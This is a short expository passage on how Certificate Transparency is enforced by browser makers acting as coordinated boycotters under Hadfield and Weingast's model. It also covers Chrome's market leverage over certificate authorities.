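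Certificate Transparency comes close to Hadfield and Weingast's model, with the browser makers as the members who boycott, and there are so few of them that they can coordinate easily. Chrome began to require the receipts in April 2018, Apple followed that October, and Firefox did so on desktop computers in 2025. These companies also decide which authorities and logs their browsers accept, and can change those rules, so they largely do three of a controller's four jobs and strongly influence the fourth, interpretation. Anyone can produce evidence against an authority, but it has little effect until a browser maker acts on it.

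Chrome accounts for well over half of web browsing. If Google rejects a certificate authority, a website owner can fairly easily buy a certificate from another one. The authority has no comparable alternative, since few websites will buy a certificate that most of their visitors' browsers refuse.
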